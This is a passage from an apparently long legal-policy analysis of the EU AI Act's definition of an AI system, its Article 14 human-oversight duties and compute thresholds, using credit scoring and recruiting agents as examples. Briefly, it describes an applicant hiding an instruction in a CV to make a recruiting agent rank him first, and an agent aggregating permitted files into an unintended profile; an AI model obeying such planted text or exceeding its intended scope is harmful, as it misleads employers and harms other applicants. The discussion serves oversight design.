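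A survey of recruiters might provide a rough estimate, but the ICO found that people who rely heavily on a score often believe they don't. The ICO got further because it could see evidence of how managers treated low-scoring candidates. An inspector in New York would need something similar, such as logs of how long recruiters spent on each application and how often they went against the score.

Employers also have a reason to resolve doubts in their own favour. Publishing an audit costs money and might reveal that the tool favours one group over another, while publishing nothing attracts little attention. The city could change this by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses scoring software in hiring and, if it considers the software out of scope, to explain why. Some explanations would be wrong, but an inspector could check them, and an employer that published nothing would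 be breaking the law however it used its software.

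## The European Union's definition of an AI system and its list of excluded software

A New York employer may be able to avoid the audit rule by giving its software's score less weight than the interview, but a bank in the EU can't avoid the AI Act's rules on credit scoring that way. The Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't make a system low-risk just by adding a human to the process. These rules apply only to an "AI system", so they don't cover scoring software that falls outside that definition. Such software would still be subject to Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated processing of any kind, including a computer applying hand-written rules.

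### The seven elements

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system in one sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide it into seven elements:

1. The system is "machine-based", so it runs on computer hardware and software.
2. Its makers designed it to operate with "varying levels of autonomy".
3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which means that it may go on learning in use.
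4. It works toward "explicit or implicit objectives".
5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
6. The outputs are things "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions".
7. They "can influence physical or virtual environments".

Most of these elements exclude very little. All software runs on a machine and has at least an implicit objective. The word "may" makes the third element optional. The Commission counts data flows and other software as virtual environments, so a program that passes a number to another program meets the seventh. Even the council's thermostat, if it is digital, meets most of them. It runs on a machine, operates on its own, has a set temperature as its objective, outputs decisions about when to switch the boiler on, and warms the house. Whether it is an AI system depends on whether it "infers".

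### Where the wording came from

The EU took most of this definition from the OECD, whose 2019 version didn't mention inference. That version defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives" and that operates with varying levels of autonomy.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act attached a list of techniques to a similar definition. The list included general statistical procedures and optimisation methods as well as machine learning, and critics objected that it would cover a lot of conventional software, as Poretschkin (2026) recounts in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*. In a compromise draft, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, replaced the list with two recitals, which are explanatory passages in a law's preamble. It also named logistic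 regression, a statistical method that banks have long used for credit scoring, as a machine-learning technique. The final Act doesn't mention logistic regression.

The OECD revised its own definition in November 2023 and has explained each change. It stopped describing a system's objectives as "human-defined" because a system can pick up objectives in training and may be able to learn new ones. ChatGPT, for example, picked up objectives partly by imitating human writing. The definition therefore no longer excludes systems that set their own goals. The OECD also added "content" to cover systems that generate text or images. The EU copied another addition, the phrase about inferring how to generate outputs.

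The OECD dropped the words "operate with varying levels" because they could seem to describe a single system whose autonomy changes over time. It had meant only that some systems are more autonomous than others. The EU kept the old wording. The reading that the OECD wanted to prevent is quite accurate for a coding agent, whose autonomy changes when its user switches approvals on or off.

### Why autonomy excludes almost nothing

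The varying levels of autonomy in the Act's definition include very low ones. Recital 12 requires only "some degree" of independence from human involvement. The European Commission takes this to exclude systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system whose user types in every input still meets the autonomy requirement if it then produces the output by itself. A pocket calculator would meet it, since the user presses the keys but doesn't work out the answer.

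Poretschkin points out that the guidelines also allow a stricter reading. They say a system has some independence if it can generate an output that no human has "explicitly and exactly specified". If writing the rules that produce an output counts as specifying it, the calculator has no autonomy. But autonomy then excludes much the same software as "infers" does, so the second element adds almost nothing. On either reading, the definition relies on "infers" to separate AI from ordinary software. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, whom Poretschkin cites, reached the same conclusion about the Act's final text.

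### What a system has to infer

Recital 12 describes inference in two ways. One is the process of obtaining outputs, which happens whenever someone uses the system. The other is a capability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which mostly matters while developers are building the system. A spam filter does both when it learns from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and then applies what it learned to each new message.

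Under Article 3(1), an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission reads this phrase as referring to the phase in which the system is built. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) similarly treats inferring *how* to reach a conclusion as the crucial capability. But the OECD, which introduced the phrase, explained it with an example of a system in use, a neural network that infers how to generate an output when it turns the pixels of a photograph into a label.

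The difference is important for credit scoring. On the OECD's account, a scoring formula arguably infers something about every applicant, wherever its numbers came from, whereas on the Commission's it matters how the bank arrived at the formula. The Commission's reading seems to fit Recital 12 better, because the recital is meant to exclude "simpler traditional software" and systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". Almost all software turns inputs into outputs, so a test that looked only at the use phase would exclude very little.

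The word "infers" covers systems whose rules were all written by people, as well as systems that learn rules from data. Recital 12 includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which experts write down facts and rules and the program reasons from them. The Commission's example is early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms using knowledge that doctors had supplied. Perhaps these systems count as AI because the program combines the rules into conclusions that nobody wrote down. But that may not distinguish them from other rule-based software, since a credit officer's forty rules may also combine in ways she never considered.

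### The four groups of excluded software

The European Commission describes four groups of systems that fall outside the definition even though they can infer "in a narrow manner". It excludes them because they have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously.

*Mathematical optimisation* covers systems that speed up or approximate an established calculation. For example, machine learning can imitate the behaviour of clouds so that a weather model runs faster, or predict the traffic on a satellite network to help allocate bandwidth.

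*Basic data processing* follows fixed instructions. The examples include a database that finds last month's customers, an ordinary spreadsheet and a dashboard that charts sales without recommending any action.

*Classical heuristics* are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer. A chess program falls into this category if it looks ahead through possible moves and rates each position with a formula its programmers wrote.

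*Simple prediction* includes forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average and estimating how many of each item a shop will sell in a day.

Some of these examples are hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The Commission excludes the chess program but lists search methods among the logic-based techniques that count as AI, and such a program mostly searches through moves. Medical expert systems count as AI in one passage, but another mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The Commission also excludes software that predicts satellite traffic but includes software that predicts energy consumption from smart meters. Each distinction may have a good reason, but developers would have to guess it when classifying a new product.

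The test for simple prediction is even odder, because it excludes a system "due to its performance" if a basic statistical rule could perform as well. Taken literally, the test means that a huge neural network that predicted share prices no better than their historical average would not be AI, but would become AI if its owners improved it. Schuett found the same fault in definitions of AI as a system that achieves its goals. The test would be a bad way to decide which lending software to regulate, because lenders can still use a model that predicts badly to refuse people loans.

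### One credit model built three ways

Suppose a bank estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will default. It uses the number of late payments, *L*, and monthly income in thousands of euros, *M*, in this formula:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = −3 + 0.9*L* − 0.1*M*.

The figures are invented. For an applicant who earns €4,000 a month and has paid late twice, *z* is −1.6 and the probability of default is about 17 per cent. With no late payments, *z* is −3.4 and the probability is about 3 per cent.

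In the first version, a credit officer chose the −3, the 0.9 and the −0.1 from experience. In the second, a computer used logistic regression to find the values that best fitted the bank's past loans. The third version replaces the formula with a neural network, which also learns from past loans but constructs its own intermediate quantities. It might learn that late payments hardly matter above a certain income, without anyone suggesting it.

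| Element | Hand-written formula | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes, on the weaker reading | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptiveness | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Objective | Implicit: avoid bad loans | Explicit: fit past loans | Explicit: fit past loans |
| Infers how to generate outputs | No, unless it counts as encoded expert knowledge | Disputed | Yes |
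| Type of output | Prediction | Prediction | Prediction |
| Influences an environment | Yes, the bank's lending system | Yes | Yes |

The hand-written and regression versions could contain the same numbers and give every applicant the same answer. If the regression version counts as AI, the two differ in legal status because of where their numbers came from.

Recital 12 supports counting the model as an AI system, since the computer derived it from data. But paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to accelerate and approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The European Commission explains that these models can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". It treats many years of established use as a possible sign of this, but neural networks have also been around for decades.

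The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the exclusion covers regression only in systems for improving optimisation. It cites paragraph 45, in which the Commission contrasts improving a system's computational performance with adjusting its "decision making models". On this reading, a regression that helps decide who gets a benefit or a loan would be in the second category and still count as AI. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* makes the same argument. A bank would prefer a broader reading that excludes anything built with logistic regression.

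Both also argue that the Commission contradicts the Act. Under Recital 12, the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", so any model that can infer should also transcend basic data processing. This objection seems unanswerable. The narrow reading is probably also the better one, though it's hard to see why the Commission named logistic regression unless it meant to reassure the people who use it.

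### Two nearly identical scorecards

Poretschkin tried to clarify the boundary by sorting systems according to how much the data shaped them. At Level 0, people fix everything. At Level 1, the data determine the numbers in a formula that people chose, as in ordinary logistic regression. At Level 2, the data also determine which alternatives are selected from a list, such as which facts about a borrower to use. At Level 3, the data determine the structure itself, as when a decision tree is grown. At Level 4, the system also learns its own way of representing the inputs, as in a neural network. On this account, Level 0 is clearly outside the Act's definition, Levels 3 and 4 are inside it, and Levels 1 and 2 are uncertain.

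To see how this worked in practice, Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard divides each fact about a borrower into ranges and assigns points to each range. Both scorecards used logistic regression for the final step. For the first, an algorithm set the ranges and a largely automatic procedure selected the facts to include. For the second, people made those choices after looking at tables of past defaults.

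The algorithm divided income into eight ranges and the people divided it into five, but the results were otherwise often almost the same. Both scorecards gave 8 points to borrowers with no payments between 30 and 59 days late. Borrowers with one such payment lost 13 points on the automatic scorecard and 14 on the manual one, and those with two or more lost 28 and 29. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, each scorecard would rank the pair correctly about 85 per cent of the time.

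The automatic scorecard is nevertheless at Level 3 and the manual one at Level 1. If paragraph 42 excludes ordinary regression, only the automatic one is an AI system. An inspector who looked only at the final regression would wrongly put both at Level 1, so Poretschkin recommends examining the whole process of building a system.

The scorecard would stay at Level 3 if an analyst merged two of the algorithm's income ranges, but it would lose what Poretschkin calls the capability to infer if people replaced all the ranges with their own. On this reading, a bank might avoid the high-risk rules by having an employee redraw all the ranges once, even though it can't avoid them by having an employee review each loan.

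### Too narrow or too broad?

Departments within the Commission also disagreed about the status of logistic regression, and the dispute delayed the guidelines, according to Bertuzzi's *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (2025). A day later, Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (2025) that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression, as banks had requested.

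Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), an analysis by lawyers, notes that lenders and insurers commonly use these methods for credit scoring and for underwriting life and health insurance. The Act lists both as high-risk uses. Many systems that would otherwise face the high-risk duties could therefore fall outside the Act altogether.

Lawmakers could reasonably impose lighter duties on regression because it is easier to understand. Anyone can read a scorecard and see that a second late payment lowers the score by 15 points, which nobody can do with a large neural network, and a formula with ten numbers is less likely to behave in unexpected ways. But these differences don't show that regression isn't AI, and a readable scorecard can still discriminate. If lawmakers put credit scoring on the high-risk list knowing how banks calculate scores, they presumably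 didn't mean to leave out one of the usual methods. Smith made a similar argument about Uber, whose reading of California's law would have exempted every test car from the testing rules. His argument was stronger, because some lenders use neural networks, and the Act would still cover them if it excluded regression.

Other critics think the definition covers too much. *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, suggests that before the guidelines the definition could be summarised as "probably capturing any reasonably complex large-scale computing system". It also criticises the "regulatory cliff", where a system is either AI or not, and favours scrutiny that increases with a system's autonomy and adaptability. The worry about ordinary software has some basis in the text, because a calculator easily passes the autonomy test and an expert system differs little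 from a long list of rules.

The European Commission responds that the vast majority of AI systems are subject to no obligations under the Act, so a video game's developer would face little burden if the game counted as AI. The law firm Linklaters calls the definition "largely academic" outside the heavily regulated uses, and says the technology in those uses will often be sophisticated enough to clearly count as AI. That may be true of facial recognition, but not of credit scoring, a heavily regulated use that relies on an old and simple technique. Expert systems that assess people for public benefits could also be hard to classify, since their rules are hand-written but may still count as encoded knowledge.

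### What the guidelines can settle

The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025. The European Commission approved and published the guidelines in draft on 6 February, but Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) noted in April that they had not yet been formally adopted. The Commission adopted them on 29 July 2025 and, despite the criticism, left the paragraphs on excluded software unchanged. Its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) dates to 19 May 2026, still refer readers to those paragraphs.

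The European Commission says the guidelines are meant to help companies decide whether the Act applies to them. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no exhaustive list of what falls inside or outside it is possible. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that "all" systems whose performance a basic statistical rule can match fall outside the definition.

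A bank that relies on paragraph 42 is therefore taking a risk, because a national authority could adopt the narrow reading and a court could ignore the paragraph. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice read "decision" broadly so that companies couldn't escape a rule by dividing up the work, and it might well read "infers" broadly for the same reason. The risk is smaller for older software because the European Commission's 2026 draft exempts systems that financial institutions put into service before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design changes significantly.

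### Agents built from several models

A coding agent easily meets the definition because its language model learned from data. It is less clear how many AI systems an agent contains. The Act defines an AI system but not an AI model, although it has separate rules for general-purpose models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes guidance under which a model is a component that needs other software to function as a system, and one system may contain several models.

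The European Commission's 2026 draft would treat several linked AI systems as one if their combined purpose is high-risk, and it expressly includes agents whose parts act together. Otherwise a company could split a hiring tool into five modules and claim that none of them selects candidates. A part can stay exempt if it is separable from the rest and provides no input to the decision.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to read applicants' payslips and passes the figures to a logistic regression, which produces the score. The language model is plainly AI and feeds the decision, so the bank couldn't exempt it as a separate clerical step. The regression's status is less clear, because the draft's rule combines several AI systems and the bank would argue that the regression isn't one. The Commission leaves such boundaries to case-by-case assessment under Article 3(1), so the answer depends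 on the meaning of "infers". If paragraph 42 does exclude regression, the bank could take the whole arrangement outside the Act by replacing the language model with a clerk who types in the figures.

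## Human oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act

If a bank's scoring software counts as a high-risk AI system, the bank needs people to watch over it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The Act never defines "human oversight". Instead, it lists what the people assigned to the job must be able to do. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, a copy of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the list has five items:

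1. understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong
2. "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts "in a safe state".

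Meeting this list takes more than having a person present. Most of it concerns what the person is able to do, so a loan officer who can override a score meets the fourth item even if she never overrides one. Article 14 also states that oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it addresses the actual effect of oversight, though only as an aim.

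The second item is odd because people can be aware of a bias and still be influenced by it. A developer might try to meet this requirement with an on-screen warning, and an inspector would struggle to show that a particular loan officer was no longer aware of the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines this difficulty in enforcing the requirement.

The Act doesn't specify how to measure whether a system is "effectively" overseen. Oversight must also be "commensurate" with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context, but the Act has no scale of autonomy like the SAE's. It is unclear what oversight a highly autonomous system needs. One developer might conclude that a person should approve more of its steps, while another might argue that this would defeat the system's purpose and that a good alarm and a stop button would be commensurate.

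Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. The organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can be especially harmful, if they consider two checks disproportionate.

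### Who has to do what

The provider, which develops the system, can build oversight measures into it, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

This split can leave nobody clearly at fault. Take the British hiring manager who glanced at the candidates her software had marked red and rejected them. Suppose she worked in the EU and had two thousand applications to review. The provider could say she was able to open every answer, and the employer could say it had trained her to do so. But the provider's choice of colours and the workload set by the employer probably both contributed to what she did. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by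 concentrating on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

Article 26 doesn't list time explicitly, but "necessary support" could sensibly be read to include enough of it, since even an employee with training and full authority can't review a case properly in four seconds.

Some employers will have the duties of both provider and deployer. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a company can become a provider by creating an agent to sift CVs or manage staff performance, or by using a general-purpose AI tool for these tasks. It would then have to design the oversight as well as staff it, which a personnel department that builds its own CV-sifting agent may not realise.

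### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Article 14 doesn't use the phrase "human in the loop", but people often use it to explain what the article requires. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to define it by what would happen if the person did nothing. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without them, and on the loop if it produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them.

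If a bank's software prepares a payment but waits for an employee to click "approve", she is in the loop. If it sends the payment after thirty seconds unless she clicks "cancel", she is on the loop. The screen could look the same in both cases, but if she goes to lunch, payments stop in the first case and continue in the second. A well-known scale of automation from 2000 puts these arrangements on neighbouring levels, five and six. Baum and Laux think this hides a change in the kind of role the person has. A developer can also make this change without announcing it, for instance by adding an automatic reply to an AutoGen agent so that it no longer waits for the person's approval.

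*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) lists a further model, "human in command". The phrase usually refers to someone with authority over the whole system, including the power to decide whether to use it. For example, a bank director who decides that software will never refuse mortgages is in command, even if she never sees an application.

Article 14 includes elements of all three kinds of oversight. The two people who confirm a face match are in the loop, the person who can press the stop button is on the loop, and the person who can decide not to use the system is, to a limited extent, in command.

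One person can have several of these roles at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, chooses a new route by itself unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to step in. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. For braking, a person can only adjust the settings beforehand, such as how close an obstacle has to be before the car brakes. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether "the system" has a human in the loop without specifying the decision.

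### Can someone approve everything and oversee nothing?

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is "systematically prepared" and in a position to consciously monitor a process and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They therefore argue that a person may provide no oversight even if every decision needs their approval.

The coding agent's user who pressed "approve" two hundred times is a good test of the claim. He was in the loop for every command, because nothing could run without his click, and he had the power to refuse. But he wasn't consciously monitoring anything and would have approved even a command to delete the company's files, so his clicks did almost nothing to reduce the risk. The claim seems plainly right in this case, and it explains why Article 14 can demand more than the "solely automated" test in data protection law, at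 least if that test depends only on whether a person took part.

Someone who approves commands without reading them can leave the same record as someone who reads every command and finds nothing to refuse. Baum and Laux accept that watching without intervening can be valuable, because the person would have stopped a bad result. A company could test this by occasionally planting an obviously wrong command or credit score and seeing whether anyone catches it, which would be better evidence than a log full of approvals.

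Baum and Laux also make a stronger claim, that a person acting as an overseer is always on the loop and never a necessary part of the process. This fits Article 14 less well, because the article itself requires two people to confirm a face match before anyone acts on it. One could answer that the two people are outside the process that produces the match and inside the one that leads to an arrest. That works, but it makes being "on the loop" depend on how the process is defined, and a company will choose the definition that suits it. Baum and Laux don't claim to be interpreting the Act's own terms, and they allow one person to be both an overseer and a necessary part of the process. They are probably right that combining the roles is risky, since someone who has to keep the process moving is badly placed to doubt it.

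### Can people do what the article asks?

In 2022 Ben Green reviewed policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. According to Wilson and colleagues, he concluded that these policies are based on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that there was no empirical evidence of the improvement they are meant to bring. He also thought the policies did harm, because an agency could adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the results by pointing to the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

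His second criticism applies less to the AI Act, at least on paper. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, explains that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Popescu (2026), in *The EU's New "High-Risk AI" Rulebook*, adds that calling a tool "human-in-the-loop" won't automatically exempt it. Article 14 also treats oversight as especially important for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a reviewer isn't supposed to make up for a bad system. A company may still blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

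Green's first criticism is harder to answer. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Green and Chen, published in 2019, in which people received an algorithm's risk assessments before making decisions. The assessments systematically changed those decisions, and in some cases made them worse or less fair, even though the people were formally in charge of the outcome.

The review by Vaccaro and colleagues was discouraging on average, but it did find gains from combining people and AI where the AI was no better than the person. Some simple arithmetic suggests one reason. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets *e* of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones but also reverses 3 per cent of the right ones. The number of errors left after the review is

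0.6*e* + 0.03(1,000 − *e*).

| Errors by the software alone | Errors after the review | Effect of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 144 | Better |
| 50 | About 59 | Worse |
| 20 | About 41 | Worse |

With these invented rates, the reviewer helps only if the software makes more than about 70 errors. Below that, the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. Wilson and colleagues infer from the review that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. That doesn't follow in this example, because the total number of errors keeps falling as the software improves, even after the reviewer starts doing more harm than good.

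Article 14 aims to reduce risks to people, so counting errors isn't quite the right test for it either. A reviewer who wrongly delays thirty loans by a day but prevents eight families from losing their homes has increased the number of errors and may still be a good overseer. Judging whether the oversight was effective requires weighing these errors against each other, and Article 14 gives no weights. Baum and Laux call this a difficult problem because there is no agreed standard of "safe enough".

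### What training, time and a better screen might change

Defenders of human oversight can reply that this evidence concerns badly arranged oversight. They can argue that a rushed reviewer who misses errors on a confusing screen should be given more time and a better screen. Wilson and colleagues note that writers on aviation have long said designers should try to prevent automation from making pilots lose track of what is happening.

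Some possible improvements are easy to make. Baum and Laux suggest software that shows reviewers when their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. A lender could also hide the score until the loan officer has written down her own view, so that she has to form one. Where the reviewer can't be independent, Baum and Laux propose further layers of oversight, in which one person looks for patterns across many decisions and another checks legal compliance. The person looking for patterns could have noticed that the British manager never picked a red candidate, even if the manager herself had not.

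An overseer needs to be trained to know the system well, but familiarity can also weaken oversight. Baum and Laux give the example of a doctor who oversees software that warns of danger in intensive care. After long use, the doctor has learned to assess risk the way the software does. He can still override an alert, but his judgement is no longer fully independent, and he may miss the same patients that the software fails to flag. Training that consists mostly of using the system could make this worse, so he would probably need regular practice without it.

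Moving people from approving each decision to supervising has a similar problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation often leaves people with the hardest part of a job while taking away the practice that kept them good at it. A supervisor who intervenes twice a year has to stay alert without being involved, then act well in a situation she has hardly ever faced. The on-the-loop role that Baum and Laux prefer may therefore be harder for people to perform than approving each decision.

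The reply is reasonable, but it is mostly an argument about what should work. It also partly supports the critics. If oversight works only when people have enough time, a good screen and practice, a law that requires "effective" oversight without specifically requiring any of these will often lead to oversight that lacks them.

### An agent that acts every twelve seconds

The list in Article 14 fits quite well when a loan officer reads a score, but it is harder to apply to an AI recruiting agent. Suppose the agent opens applications, looks up employers, scores candidates, writes notes and sends emails, taking 300 actions an hour. A person checking every action would have twelve seconds for each.

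| The overseer must be able to | Loan officer with one score | Person overseeing the recruiting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Yes, with training | Can learn its general limits, but can't watch every action |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Yes, for what it is worth | Yes, with more pressure to trust the agent |
| Interpret the output | Usually | The shortlist, perhaps, but few of the steps behind it |
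| Disregard, override or reverse | Yes, before the bank replies | Can reject the shortlist, but can't unsend an email |
| Stop it safely | Yes | Can stop it, perhaps with half the applicants rejected and half unread |

The power not to use the agent is least affected, because it doesn't depend on speed. A stop button can still work too, though a "safe state" is harder to arrange than for a machine that can simply switch off. Monitoring and reversal are most affected, but a company could partly restore both by making the agent save emails as drafts and keep a copy of each record before changing it.

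The overseer could check a random sample of the 300 actions. If she reads ten and 60 of the 300 share the same fault, she has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. If only three are bad, her chance is about 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore useful for finding common faults but can easily miss a rare disaster. She can still prevent harm if the agent holds its emails until she has checked the sample, whereas a check the next morning can only improve what the agent does later. Britain's data protection regulator does not accept sampling as human involvement, because its test applies to the decision about each person. Article 14 concerns oversight of a system, which leaves more room for sampling. However, the abilities it lists for overseers include disregarding the output "in any particular situation", which is impossible for an email they did not see before it was sent.

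The overseer could instead approve the agent's plan at the start. This takes little time and gives her something she can understand. But an agent changes what it does in response to what it reads, including text from people with their own aims. An applicant might hide an instruction in a CV telling the agent to rank him first, and the approved plan would not show this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that software check permission every time an agent uses a tool, instead of granting broad permission when it starts.

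That amounts to approving limits that the software then enforces. The employer might allow the agent to read applications and draft emails but not to send rejections or open staff records. Baum and Laux call this kind of control anticipatory and think it may still work when agents act too fast for anyone to react. They distinguish it from ordinary design by requiring that a person can inspect what the system does and revise the limits. Even with good limits, an agent could read a hundred files, each of which it has permission to open, and combine them into a profile that nobody meant it to create. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting such aggregation one of the main unsolved problems.

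Limits alone probably wouldn't satisfy Article 14, which requires people to be able to oversee the system while it is in use. They also wouldn't make anyone an overseer under Baum and Laux's definition, which requires monitoring and the ability to intervene. Limits combined with monitoring, a stop button and human approval of the most serious steps are much more likely to satisfy the article. If twenty of the 300 actions are rejections, a person could spend the whole hour reviewing them at three minutes each. An employer that bought the agent to save staff time may object, but oversight "commensurate" with the risk to a job applicant could easily require something close to this.

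### Standards, guidance and the delay

Companies would normally look to technical standards to learn what "effectively" requires in practice. Data Protection Report says the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the Act at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to a finished standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the matching requirement. By May 2026 the two bodies had released three drafts for public comment, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. None was specifically about human oversight, and most of the other standards were still in preparation.

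The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) covers which systems are high-risk, but the Commission had so far only promised guidelines on how to meet the requirements. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's guidelines must cover both Article 14 and the deployer's duties in Article 26.

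The Omnibus also postponed the duties, which were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Systems for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk because they are certain regulated products, or safety components of those products, have until 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers blamed the delay on late standards and guidance and on slow progress in setting up national authorities. They said keeping the old date would have raised costs unjustifiably.

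There is a fair case for the delay. A company that had to prove "effective" oversight in August 2026 would have had to guess what "effective" meant, and national authorities might have accepted different interpretations. But the extra time helps only if someone uses it to define the word. If a standard merely repeated the five abilities, companies would be about as uncertain in December 2027 as they are now.

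If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside Article 14 for years. The exemption should help makers of agents less, because they tend to change their products often, though they will have a reason to argue that each change is not significant. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

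The Omnibus also weakened a related duty. Every provider and deployer of AI previously had to ensure that its staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The separate requirement to assign oversight of high-risk systems to competent, trained people remains. For example, an employer will eventually have to show that the person overseeing its recruiting agent is competent, but won't have to guarantee the AI literacy of colleagues who use the agent every day.

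The Omnibus briefly mentions agents. Its list of technologies for the bodies that assess high-risk systems includes "Agentic AI" under "emerging AI technologies" but does not define the term. An assessor who looks up the code will still have to decide whether a person with a stop button and twelve seconds per action can oversee the agent effectively.

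## Computing power as the legal measure of capability

An employer's recruiting agent usually runs on a language model that another company trained, and the AI Act has separate rules for that company. Those rules are stricter for more capable models, but capability is hard to establish by testing. The EU, California and New York therefore all rely on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

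### Two vague phrases and two numbers

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. A model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

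A developer can't easily check whether a model fits either phrase. The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, and the test for high-impact capabilities depends on what other companies' models can do. But the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and raising the exponent by one means ten times as much computing. The European Commission said in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models.

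The Act has no such number for "significant generality", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added one. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The draft had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of the smaller models it had examined, which universities and non-profits had trained for research, were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

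The guidelines give one example of a model that counts as general-purpose and nine that do not. The one that counts was trained on a broad range of internet text with 10^24 FLOP. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, even if its training took just as much computing power and it produces text. Models that only play chess, forecast the weather or repair damaged photographs do not count either. A song generator meets the criterion because lyrics are language, but the Commission excludes it because it can do only one kind of task.

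Eight of the nine excluded models used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. They are excluded because their abilities are narrow, which a developer cannot judge from the compute figure. The Commission acknowledges this limitation, calling compute an "imperfect proxy" and the threshold only indicative. A model below 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

### Six times parameters times tokens

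A developer trains a language model on text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the usual estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

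Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is

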